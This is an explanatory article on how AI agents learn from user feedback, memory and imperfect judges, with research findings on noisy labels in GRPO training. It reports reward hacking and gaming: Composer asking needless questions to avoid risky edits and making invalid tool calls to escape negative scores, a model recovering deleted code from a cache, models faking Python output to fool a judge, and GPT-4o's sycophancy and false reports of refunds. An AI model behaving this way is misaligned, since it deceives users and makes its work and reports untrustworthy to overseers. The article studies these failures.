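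In real conversations, Qwen3-8B classified 19.4% of the points as Fixes, 42.9% as Specs and 37.7% as Null. After training on them, its score rose from 82.6 to 86.4 on IFEval and from 44.5 to 47.7 on AlpacaEval 2.0. When the researchers let Specs train the default behavior too, Qwen3-8B lost almost all of this gain, and a second model, Ministral3-14B, kept less than half of its own. This supports the earlier suspicion about the vegan pasta recipe, that one user's preference makes a poor default for everyone.

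Training examples in which the right decision was to leave the answer unchanged also mattered. Without them, Qwen3-8B's IFEval score dropped to 72.2, well below where it had started.

The sorting is based on how widely a correction applies, not whether it is true. If a customer wrongly says "The refund should be $60", that would probably count as a Fix, since any valid message has to state the right amount, and the mistake would then enter the default behavior. Li and colleagues had another model check the sorting, and its labels matched for 84.4% of the Fixes from real conversations. But it also checked only scope, so it would not have caught a false correction.

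Their data is also a reason for caution about experiments with simulated users, including those of Wang and colleagues. A model rated whether the first piece of feedback in each task was relevant, identified a fault, and was specific enough to act on. Simulated feedback met all three conditions in 97.0% of tasks, and real feedback in 50.4%.

### Written lessons

A memory system stores feedback as text and does not change the weights. Gallego (2026), in *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool*, gave agents a folder of text files. After receiving feedback, the agent writes a general principle into a new file or edits an existing one, and decides how to resolve contradictions between old and new feedback. Before the next task, it lists the file names and opens those that look relevant. Over a mixed series of 12 writing tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.78 with this memory and 0.52 without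 it. The feedback came from a model that had the scoring rubric, so the agent's notes in effect recorded the criteria used to score it.

*Learning on the Job*, Tablan and colleagues' study of simulated banking tasks, uses a harder test because success depends on the final state of the bank's database. Mistral Large's success rate rose from 6.4% without memory to 10.3% with lessons from verdicts and 17.0% with lessons from full corrections, the 1.6-fold and 2.6-fold gains mentioned earlier. Lessons from corrections raised the success rate of a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, from 24.8% to 39.7%. These figures come from single runs with error-free feedback. The researchers work for The Memory Company and were testing the company's memory system, Spark, so they have a commercial interest in the result.

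Corrections helped the agent solve more tasks, but less reliably. After solving a task once, Mistral Large solved it again on the next attempt 88% of the time with lessons from verdicts and 65% with lessons from corrections.

The lessons also seem to have helped mainly with the tasks that produced them. The agent attempted all 97 tasks once before repeating any, so by the end of the first round its memory held lessons from most of the other tasks. Yet any advantage over an agent without memory in that round was small enough to be chance. Tablan and colleagues suggest that each task depends on its own rule. Li and colleagues tested four other memory systems on new requests, and all four lowered Qwen3-8B's average score, from 49.2 without memory to between 43.0 and 47.5. A shop that answers the same few questions every day may therefore gain much more from written lessons than one whose requests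 vary.

Wrong feedback could do particular harm in Spark as Tablan and colleagues set it up. The agent labels a rule from a correction "VERIFIED RULE" and is instructed not to contradict or weaken it later. This instruction is useful when corrections are right, but if an employee wrongly tells the shop's agent to refund the list price, it protects the mistake. When a new lesson repeats an existing one, Spark also merges it into the existing lesson as supporting evidence, so several customers with the same misunderstanding could make a false rule look well founded.

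### When a record of failure backfires

Within a single task, the transcript serves as short-term memory. When a tool call fails, most agent software adds the call and the error message to the transcript and lets the model continue, on the assumption that it will avoid the same mistake. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested this assumption on six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Among four candidate calls, the average probability of the failed call rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it.

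To find out why, Gumaan kept the call the same and changed the result beside it to a failure, a success or a neutral acknowledgement. The presence of the call alone accounted for 83% of the effect and the error message made little difference, so the models were mostly copying text already in their context.

Gumaan then let one of the models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work freely on 24 office tasks. With the usual transcript, 31% of its failed actions exactly repeated an earlier failure. Blocking the model from writing the failed text again cut the rate to 8%. Replacing the failed call with a short description of what went wrong cut it to 16%, although with so few tasks that drop could be chance. An instruction not to repeat failed calls had no clear effect. Deleting the failure from the transcript raised the rate to 80%, because the model always chose its most likely output and the deletion returned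 it to the same situation that had produced the error.

Neither blocking the call nor describing it raised the share of tasks the agent solved, so repeating the call less did not lead the agent to the right one. The effect was weaker in larger models of the same family, and the experiments don't show whether it persists in the much larger models that most companies use. Gumaan also tested transcripts rather than stored lessons. Still, a developer whose agent runs on a small model has some reason to store "the refund used the wrong order number" instead of the failed call.

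### Weights and memory compared

| | Change in the weights | Change in memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reach | Can affect every user and request | Affects requests for which the agent retrieves the lesson |
| Reversal | Restore an earlier version or train against the error | Edit or delete the lesson |
| How long an error lasts | Until a reversal or a new model | Until someone finds it, possibly through several models |

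A change in the weights can reach requests that look nothing like the original. If the agent learns from the lamp to trust customers about prices, it may also start trusting them about delivery dates. A lesson in memory does nothing until the agent retrieves it. Its reach then depends on who shares the memory, since a note in one customer's file affects only her, while a rule in a store like Spark can affect every agent the company runs. (Attackers can exploit this by planting false lessons, which a later section covers.)

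Nobody can simply delete from the weights the belief that refunds follow the list price. Developers can restore a *checkpoint*, a saved version of the weights, but they lose everything the model has learned since. If the coding agent that Jackson and colleagues describe learned an error on Monday and the developers noticed on Friday, they might have to discard about 19 updates. Contrary feedback can also undo a lesson. Kleine Buening and colleagues reversed a simulated user's preferences after 250 exchanges, and the model soon followed the new ones. A model with a false belief about refunds might never receive such feedback, because customers who receive too much money rarely complain.

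Deleting a line of text is easier, but it may not remove every trace of a false lesson. Spark combines related lessons into new ones, which could remain after someone deletes the original. And if developers later fine-tune the model on conversations in which it followed a false rule, the error enters the weights as well.

Memory can also outlast the model that wrote it. Tablan and colleagues gave each of their two models the lessons the other had written from corrections. Mistral Large's success rate rose from 6.4% to 28.9%, and Claude Sonnet 5's from 24.8% to 31.4%. A company that replaces its model can therefore keep what the old one learned, but the new model will also get any false rules in the memory.

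## What wrong labels do to learning

In the earlier example of disputes over damaged goods, the shop's agent succeeded 20% of the time, and only 36% of the attempts that the judge accepted were correct. Training on the accepted attempts would probably still improve the agent, because they were correct more often than its attempts overall. Wrong labels can slow learning, stop it or reverse it. The result depends on how much more often the judge accepts successes than failures, and on whether its mistakes follow a pattern that the agent can learn.

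### Copying what the judge accepts

Suppose developers fine-tune the agent on the attempts that the judge accepted, and training works perfectly, so that the new agent succeeds and fails in the same proportions as those attempts. Let s be the agent's success rate, TP the share of successes that the judge accepts, and FP the share of failures that it accepts. The new success rate is then

s′ = s × TP / [s × TP + (1 − s) × FP]

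which is the judge's precision. The rule is simpler in terms of odds, the ratio of successes to failures:

s′ / (1 − s′) = s / (1 − s) × TP / FP

Each round of training on the attempts a judge accepts multiplies the agent's odds of success by TP/FP, where TP is the share of successes the judge accepts and FP is the share of failures it accepts. A judge that accepts 80% of successes and 40% of failures doubles the odds, so an agent that starts with a 20% success rate (odds of 1 to 4) rises to 33%, 50% and 67% over three rounds. If the judge accepts 40% of successes and 80% of failures, the odds halve each round and the success rate falls to 11%, 6% and 3%.

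The agent therefore improves only if the Youden index, J = TP − FP, is above zero. When J is zero, the accepted attempts are a smaller sample of the same mixture, so copying them changes nothing.

J shows whether the agent will improve or get worse, but not how fast. A very strict judge that accepts 10% of successes and 1% of failures has a J of 0.09, while a lenient one that accepts 95% of successes and 50% of failures has a J of 0.45. Yet one round of copying accepted attempts raises the agent's success rate from 20% to 71% with the strict judge and only to 32% with the lenient one. The 71% is an ideal, and real fine-tuning would fall well short of it because the strict judge accepts just 28 of every 1,000 attempts, which leaves few examples to learn from.

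### Learning from groups of attempts

Many developers use a form of reinforcement learning called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which also learns from rejected attempts. The agent attempts the same request several times, and the judge labels each attempt 1 (good) or 0 (bad). The training software then calculates an *advantage* for each attempt:

A = (label − group mean) / group standard deviation

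The standard deviation measures how much the labels in the group vary. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the judge accepts two attempts out of eight, each accepted attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each rejected one gets −0.58. If it accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from that group. A real customer sends her request only once, so the shop would have to run the extra attempts in a copy of its systems.

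To see what labelling errors do here, let "truth" be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The average label is

E[label | truth] = FP + J × truth

The judge that accepts 80% of successes and 40% of failures gives successes an average label of 0.8 and failures 0.4. Subtracting the group mean removes FP, the 0.4 common to all attempts, and leaves J, the difference of 0.4 between a success and a failure. The result is then divided by σ, the standard deviation of the labels. The amount by which the average success now scores above the average failure is called the *advantage gap*. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that it equals J/σ.

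For an agent that succeeds 20% of the time, this judge labels 48% of attempts good, which makes σ about 0.50 and the gap 0.8. With a perfect judge, σ would be 0.40 and the gap 2.5. The judge's errors therefore reduce the push towards success to about a third of its strength but don't change its direction.

Rad and colleagues use this to describe how p, the probability of failure, changes during training:

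dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether the agent improves. If J is positive, failures gradually disappear. If it is zero, the agent drifts without improving, and if it is negative, failures come to dominate. The last two factors also make learning slow when the agent nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds. An agent that never succeeds can't improve, even with a perfect judge, because there is no success to reinforce.

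### Collapse below zero

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipping some of the test results. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems on the first try. The table shows its average score over five runs, after two passes through the training data.

| Successes accepted | Failures accepted | J | Problems solved |
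| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The last two judges differ by only ten percentage points in how often they accept failures, but the model trained with one ended roughly where it began, while the performance of the model trained with the other collapsed. The researchers suspect that overlong answers contributed to the collapse. As a model gets worse, it may write answers that exceed the length limit, and the software scores those as failures whether or not they were on course to be correct. This would have pushed J further below zero.

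Of the two judges with a J of 0.3, the one that made false accepts also gave worse results. The advantage gap may explain this. When an agent succeeds about 13% of the time, the judge that rejects most successes labels only 4% of attempts good, so σ is small and the gap is about 1.6. The judge that accepts most failures labels 74% good, and the gap is about 0.7. When an agent succeeds 90% of the time, the order reverses, and the gap is about 0.7 for the judge that rejects most successes and 1.8 for the one that accepts most failures. By this reasoning, false accepts slow learning more than false rejects do while the agent is weak, but less once it is strong.

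This could help explain a conflicting result. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* describes similar experiments on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in which accuracy fell faster with false rejects than with false accepts. The school problems may have been easier for the models in that study than the Python problems were for Rad's models. But the two studies also used models of different sizes, so this explanation is only a guess.

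### Does more training close the gap?

If J is above zero, the equation for p has the same end point however many errors the judge makes. Rad and colleagues call this "rate, not fate". With a judge whose J is 0.5, the agent would need roughly twice as many training steps as with a perfect judge, but it would end up just as good. Their runs were too short to confirm this. The models trained with imperfect judges were still behind when training stopped.

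*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tests whether more computing power can make up for wrong labels. The researchers trained two small models on labels with deliberately added errors and increased the number of attempts per problem. The models remained less accurate than those trained on correct labels, and each increase in computing improved accuracy much less than the one before. The researchers did not vary the length of training, so a much longer run might still have closed the gap.

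Theory gives a reason to expect a lasting gap. Developers often add a *KL penalty*, which discourages the model from moving far from its original behavior. Training then settles where the pull of the labels balances the penalty. Wrong labels weaken that pull but not the penalty, so the model ends up closer to its original behavior. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that under such a penalty, random errors always lower the final success rate.

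A positive J doesn't show how much wrong labels will lower a model's score, because the loss varies widely. In one of their experiments, the judge accepted 30% of wrong answers to mathematics problems and rejected 40% of correct ones. The model Qwen3-4B solved 24.9% of test problems after this training, compared with 52.2% after training on correct labels. With the same error rates, Llama-3.2-3B solved 52.6%, compared with 52.8% after training on correct labels. Gupta and Joshi note that these runs left out clipping, a common limit on how much a single update can change the model. When the researchers restored it in a short test, the score with wrong labels rose by about 6 points.

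### Errors with a pattern

All these calculations assume random errors. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines an error as random if its probability depends only on whether the attempt truly succeeded. The probability of a systematic error also depends on some feature of the request or answer, such as a keyword.

The simple model of copying shows why this matters. Take the judge that accepts 80% of successes and 40% of failures, and suppose its false accepts are all the same mistake. It always accepts refunds that ignore a discount code, which make up 40% of the agent's failures, and always rejects every other kind of failure. The error rates at the start are the same as before, but the results soon differ:

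| Round | Success rate, random errors | Success rate, one mistake always accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 50% | 29% |
| 3 | 67% | 24% |

After the first round, the only failures left are refunds that ignore a discount code. The judge accepts all of these failures but only 80% of the successes, so J has fallen from 0.4 to −0.2 even though the judge hasn't changed. The agent has learned to fail in the one way that the judge doesn't detect, and a company that measured J only once, before training, wouldn't know that it had fallen.

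Egashira and colleagues tested the effect on real models by planting errors in a judge. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 updates each on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, then tested them on new sums. A program can always check the answers to these sums.

| Judge used in training | Qwen, correct answers | OLMo, correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
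| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, the models got 20.6% and 16.2% right. Random errors did little harm, apart from false rejects in OLMo. With the word "Certainly", both models stopped improving partway, and with "python" they ended up far worse than before training. False accepts can be very rare at the start of such a run, so a model may collapse even when J starts close to 1.

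The two words had different effects because models used them differently. Models that learned to use "Certainly" put it at the start of an otherwise normal calculation. Soon nearly every answer contained the word, so nearly every answer in a group got the same label, which left the models nothing to learn from. Models that learned to use "python" began writing what looked like a Python program and making up its output. In one example, the model gave −33.0534 for the sum above, when the correct answer is 79.637. The judge accepted such answers every time, so training replaced correct arithmetic with invented results.

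To predict which outcome to expect, Egashira and colleagues calculate a phrase's *conditional advantage*. They take all the answers that contain the phrase before training and average the advantages that a perfect judge would have given them. A positive number means that answers with the phrase tend to be better than the others. They then trained 51 models, each with a judge that always accepted a different three-word phrase. Four of them show the pattern:

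| Phrase | Answers containing it at the start | Conditional advantage | Correct answers after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases associated with good answers spread through the model's output and stop its progress early. A phrase associated with bad answers is harmless if it is rare, because the model learns to calculate correctly before it discovers the phrase as a shortcut. If the phrase is common, the model collapses. When the phrase was "reason step by", which appears in the prompt, the model ended up repeating the prompt over and over instead of answering.

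The same flaw in a judge can therefore ruin one model and leave another unharmed. When the researchers used a version of Qwen already trained to follow instructions, it never wrote "python" during training and learned as well as it would have with a perfect judge. Gupta and Joshi describe a real example of a harmless flaw. In Zhang's study of the MBPP programming exercises, incomplete tests raised the model's training reward but didn't change its accuracy on held-out problems, and the number of wrong programs that passed didn't grow over 800 steps.

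A judge that makes fewer errors can still train a worse model. In one pair of experiments, the first judge accepted answers that were slightly too high or too low, while the second accepted errors in only one direction. The second judge wrongly accepted fewer answers at the start, but the models trained with it did worse, probably because it pushed them to overestimate or underestimate consistently. Customers' complaints are also one-sided, since few people object to a refund that is too large, so an agent trained on them could drift towards overpaying.

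Systematic false rejects were much less harmful, because a model can learn to avoid whatever triggers them. Egashira and colleagues tried a judge that rejected every answer in English. The judge rejected nearly everything at first, but Qwen switched to Chinese and then learned arithmetic as usual, but later. OLMo instead added repetitive English words that confused the language detector. If the judge rejects every attempt at one kind of request, a model can't avoid the rejections this way and learns nothing about such requests.

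The experiments also suggest that models exploit a shortcut only if it is rewarded reliably enough. When the judge accepted "python" answers only 80% of the time, training was very slow but neither model collapsed completely, and at 50% the models stopped using the shortcut. Using a perfect judge for one update in every ten got the models past most of the plateaus, but preventing the collapse required using it for every second update. In most cases the models still kept the trigger phrase and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

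### Two papers that seem to disagree

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short Python exercises, using "verifier" to mean a judge. When they reversed the labels for 20% of the groups of attempts, the model scored within 1 percentage point of its score with correct labels. At 30% it scored about 2 points lower, and from 40% its score dropped substantially. They tested on only 90 problems, and the uncertainty is larger than these differences. At 20%, the true effect could be anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

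Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined an earlier experiment that trained a model on mathematics problems using an answer key meant to contain only wrong answers. That model had come within 5 points of one trained on correct answers. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of the supposedly wrong answers and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers but the original key listed only one, and in other cases the checking software had failed to recognize a correct answer in a different format.

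Cleaning the whole set with GPT-5 Pro, verification software and manual review removed 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers because they were correct. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining wrong answers produced scores 8.5 to 10 points lower than training on correct answers, depending on the test. The model did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Training it with random numbers as the answer key left it worse than before training.

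The main difference between the two papers is the kind of error. Plesner and colleagues reversed all the labels in a group at once, which turns every advantage A into −A. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is

(1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p) × A

so at 20% the push towards success keeps 60% of its strength. They also drew the errors afresh each time a problem came up, so a problem with reversed labels in one round would usually have correct ones in the next.

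Even random errors did more damage when they affected single attempts rather than whole groups. At a 10% error rate, the model's best score was 0.864 with errors on single attempts (from only two runs), 0.891 with errors on whole groups, and 0.900 with correct labels. When all eight attempts in a group are correct, reversing every label causes no update because the labels are still identical. But reversing just one makes a correct attempt look like the only failure, so training pushes the model strongly away from it.

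When the answer key in Zhu and Kang's data contains a wrong answer, the judge accepts that answer and rejects the correct one every time the question comes up, so J for that question is never above zero. The wrong answers also came from the model itself. Because it already tended to make these mistakes, its average reward during training was 149% higher than with the correct answer key.

Even a model trained only on wrong answers didn't collapse as Rad's did, probably because a wrong answer to one mathematics problem mostly doesn't carry over to the next, while useful habits such as using the required answer format do. The shop may fare worse, because a misread discount rule would affect every later order with a discount.

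Zhu and Kang found similar losses from human errors. They reviewed 600 training examples from BIRD, a widely used set of database questions paired with queries that should retrieve the answers, and corrected 372 of them, or 62%. Five large models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones.

Gupta and Joshi reconcile the two papers in the same way, as studies of different kinds of error. The effect of wrong labels also depends on the model. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced some correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. With up to 30% of answers wrong, most models learned about as well as from correct answers. Qwen models still improved at mathematics and science with 70% wrong, but Llama models, and Qwen models on graph puzzles, did clearly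 worse once 50% were wrong.

Rahman and colleagues' result sounds more optimistic than Zhu and Kang's partly because the two groups describe similar numbers differently. Zhu and Kang measured a loss of 1.5 points with 10% wrong answers, which Rahman and colleagues might call close to clean training. A model can also improve on its starting point and still perform far worse than it would have with correct labels. If the checker used to find the "wrong" answers also rejected some correct ones, the true share of errors would be lower than 70%.

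Rahman and colleagues think that models tolerate wrong labels better when they already know the subject. Llama earned nearly the same training reward on mathematics no matter how many answers were wrong, which suggests that it was memorizing the answer key. To test whether prior knowledge helps, the researchers gave a small Llama model further training on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then fine-tuned it on worked examples of reasoning. The model then improved substantially even when 70% of the answers were wrong. Fine-tuning on the worked examples alone did not have this effect. A company may therefore find that a judge's error rate is tolerable for one model or type of request but not for another.

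### Dividing out the errors

If a company knows how often its judge errs, it can try to correct for the errors during training. The method, called *noise correction*, reverses the equation for the average label:

corrected label = (label − FP) / J

For the judge that accepts 80% of successes and 40% of failures, a good label becomes (1 − 0.4) / 0.4 = 1.5 and a bad label becomes (0 − 0.4) / 0.4 = −1. Successes then get an average of 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × (−1) = 1, and failures get 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × (−1) = 0. These averages match the labels a perfect judge would have given, but any single label may still be wrong.

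The correction has no effect in ordinary GRPO. It subtracts the same constant from every label and divides every label by another, and GRPO cancels both changes when it subtracts the group mean and divides by the standard deviation. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore use one of two variants. The first, Dr. GRPO, omits the division by the standard deviation. The second divides by an estimate of what the standard deviation would have been with correct labels.

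To estimate the error rates, they set aside 20% of the training problems, altered half of the correct answers to make them wrong, and counted the mistakes made by the judge, an existing model that scores answers. The largest gain was on school mathematics, where Llama-3.2-1B rose from 52.5% to 59.2%. On programming problems, one model gained 1.5 points and another gained 0.1. The altered answers may not resemble an agent's own mistakes, so the estimated rates could be wrong for the answers the judge sees in training.

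The gains may also not come from removing errors. In Dr. GRPO, subtracting the group mean already removes FP, so the correction only divides every advantage by J. This strengthens the labels' influence relative to the KL penalty but doesn't identify which labels are wrong. Egashira and colleagues describe an earlier correction method as effectively a change in the learning rate. In one of El Mansouri's experiments with planted errors, a model trained on corrected labels reached 71.0%, while the same model trained on entirely correct labels reached 65.7%. The researchers suggest that the correction may help the model generalize, but larger updates could also explain the result.

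A company most needs the correction when its judge is least accurate, but that is also when estimating J takes the most checked examples. El Mansouri and colleagues give a formula for the number needed. Estimating J to within 20% of its true value with 95% confidence takes about 1,370 checked successes and the same number of checked failures when J is 0.4, and about 21,900 of each when J is 0.1.

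Zhu and Kang tested a related correction method on their wrong answer keys and gave it the true error rate, which a company would have to estimate. With half the answers wrong, neither this method nor four other modified training algorithms consistently beat ordinary GRPO by more than 2 points, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on correct answers. On the database questions, models trained with the correction scored 5.1 to 16.3 points below those trained on correct answers, and one did much worse with the correction than without it.

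It failed because these errors depend on the question, and the correction uses the same rates for every question. Suppose half of the shop's refunds involve a discount code, and the agent succeeds equally often with and without one:

| Kind of order | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No discount | 90% | 10% | 0.8 |
| Discount | 20% | 60% | −0.4 |
| All orders | 55% | 35% | 0.2 |

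Judging by the last row, the shop would divide every advantage by 0.2, making it five times as large. This speeds up learning on ordinary orders, but on orders with a discount, where the labels push the agent towards failure, it makes that push five times as strong.

El Mansouri and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for different kinds of request, but leave this for future work. The shop could then divide by −0.4 on discount orders, which would reverse the direction in which training pushes the agent. But it would first have to discover that discounts are the problem and check the true outcomes of many such refunds, and by then it would know enough to fix the judge.

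## When the agent learns to win good feedback instead of doing the task

A judge's errors can shape an agent even if nobody sets out to exploit them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the shop's payment tool is down and customers can't see the error message. The agent reports the failure in 95 of 100 replies, and in the other five it happens to write that the refund is on its way. Customers give a thumbs-up to 20% of the honest replies and 90% of the false ones. Each round of training on approved replies multiplies the odds of a false reply by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, so the share of false replies grows from 5% to 19%, 52% and 83% over three rounds. This can happen without any plan to deceive, as long as the agent occasionally writes the false reply.

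Researchers call this *reward hacking*: raising the measured reward without achieving what its designers wanted to measure. Egashira and colleagues planted flaws in their judges on purpose, but user feedback comes with its own. An agent can exploit them in at least three ways:

| Behavior | What changes | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pleasing | The answer moves towards what the user wants to hear | The agent agrees that the customer paid $60 without checking the order |
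| Manipulating | The user's beliefs or choices move towards approval | The agent says a failed refund went through, or talks her out of asking for one |
| Avoiding judgment | The attempt never gets a bad label | The agent keeps asking for details, so there is no refund to get wrong |

Developers can catch flattery and lies by checking a sample of labels against the true outcomes. When the agent avoids being judged, there may be no label to check, so developers also have to track how often it does the work at all.

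### Composer's two exploits

Jackson and colleagues at Cursor, which makes a code editor, describe how the company's coding agent, Composer, learns from its users. Composer can get new weights every five hours. Software in the editor turns users' reactions into rewards. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current checkpoint, updates all the weights, and tests the result for serious regressions. If it passes, users get the new version.

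Because the cycle is short, the feedback is about almost the same model that the update changes. With older data, they warn, training is more likely to push a behavior past the point where it helps. The signal is also noisy. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says the company looks for signs that a user was "happy or sad" about a response. Cursor needs large batches of these signals to see progress. The model must also be good before this training starts, or people won't use it and there will be no feedback.

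Cursor ran an A/B test of Composer 1.5, giving different versions to different groups of users. With the new training, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses came 10.3% faster. These are small gains on measures that resemble the rewards, so they are weak evidence that the code got better. A model can raise the share of edits kept by doing less. Suppose it makes 100 edits and users keep 70. If it skips the 20 riskiest, of which users would have kept eight, they keep 62 of the remaining 80. The share rises from 70% to 77.5%, but users end up with less finished work.

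Cursor's Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because part of its reward came from the edits it made and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never discouraged it from asking more. Cursor noticed through monitoring that Composer was editing less, and changed the reward function to stop the decline. Without that change, the rate of editing would have dropped steeply.

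The other exploit came from a data-cleaning rule. Cursor had discarded every example with an invalid tool call, and Composer learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail at the task. Suppose a success scores +1 and a failure −1. On a task that Composer completes 20% of the time, a genuine attempt scores −0.6 on average, while an invalid call gets no score. Training never rewarded invalid calls directly, since a discarded example causes no update. But it made failed genuine attempts less likely, which shifted probability to other outputs, including invalid calls. Cursor fixed this by keeping invalid calls in the data as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how the company found the problem.

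### Do real users catch cheating?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live use but also harder for a model to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want their work done and are less forgiving, so each attempted hack effectively alerts developers to a flaw.

This argument has some merit. Cassano says that models sometimes recognize a simulated environment and try tricks there that they don't use in production. Training on real sessions removes that difference, and unlike a test suite, a user can complain about a useless answer.

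However, Composer's own exploits are poor support for the argument. Cursor caught the needless questions through monitoring, and there is no sign that complaints exposed them, although every user who got one could see it. Cursor was discarding whole examples that contained broken tool calls, so even an angry reply to one would not have affected training. Cheating can also be detected in simulations. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes simulated tasks in which a later model was supposed to write missing code. The model instead recovered a deleted function signature from a leftover cache file in one case, and decompiled a program to reconstruct part of a library in another. Cursor found both with automated monitoring tools.

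The argument also assumes that the reward captures what users want. If it does, Jackson and colleagues write, a higher reward means a better model by definition. But both exploits arose because the reward did not capture what users want. Even a perfect measure of what users want would miss harm they can't see, such as the security holes that Baumann and colleagues found in code developers had kept. Real users make cheating harder only when they notice it and react, and their reaction lowers the reward.

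### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, because it made the model too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains such models with several rewards, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT, along with fresher data and changes to the use of memory. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

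A small shift in weighting can be enough. The scores below are invented:

| | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main reward | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Predicted user rating | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Total, ratings weighted 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Total, ratings weighted 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The main reward still prefers the honest answer in both cases, but with the higher weight on ratings, training favors the flattering one.

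The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's offline tests had generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that its behavior was "slightly off", but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI gave the test results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

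The A/B test was not an independent check on the training. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model. If users tend to reward agreement, that tendency affects both the training and the test, so the test results will appear to support the training.

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, early use had made the model's sycophancy clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later added tests for sycophancy to its release process. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Users give a thumbs-up based on how an answer feels when they read it, but bad advice may take weeks to cause harm.

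OpenAI's account is the company's early assessment of its own failure, and it includes no experiment that removed only the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that other studies linking training on human preferences to sycophancy are also mostly observational, and often can't separate the effect of the reward from that of the training algorithm.

Real ratings contain the bias that OpenAI suspected. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined more than 500,000 user-rated conversations with the chatbot Claude. A model flagged those with "disempowerment potential", for example because Claude had confirmed a delusion, passed judgment on a user's partner, or written every message the user should send. The flagged conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which users had visibly adopted a false belief. Ratings fell well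 below average when users had acted on the advice and showed signs of regret in the conversation. The bias is therefore worst when users never discover the harm. The researchers couldn't see how the same users would have rated a better answer, so the comparison doesn't prove that the harmful behavior itself earned the approval.

A company can put a *preference model* between the ratings and the agent, to score answers by how much people should prefer them. The same study tested one that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. When the model chose among up to 32 answers to prompts designed to invite disempowering behavior, it picked disempowering answers about as often as they occurred. It hadn't absorbed much of the users' bias, but it didn't correct for that bias either.

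### Targeting the users who can be manipulated

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when user ratings are the only reward in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training and almost always behaved well. In each round, another language model played users who talked with it and rated its answers. The researchers then trained the model on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations with KTO, which needs only good and bad labels. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds.

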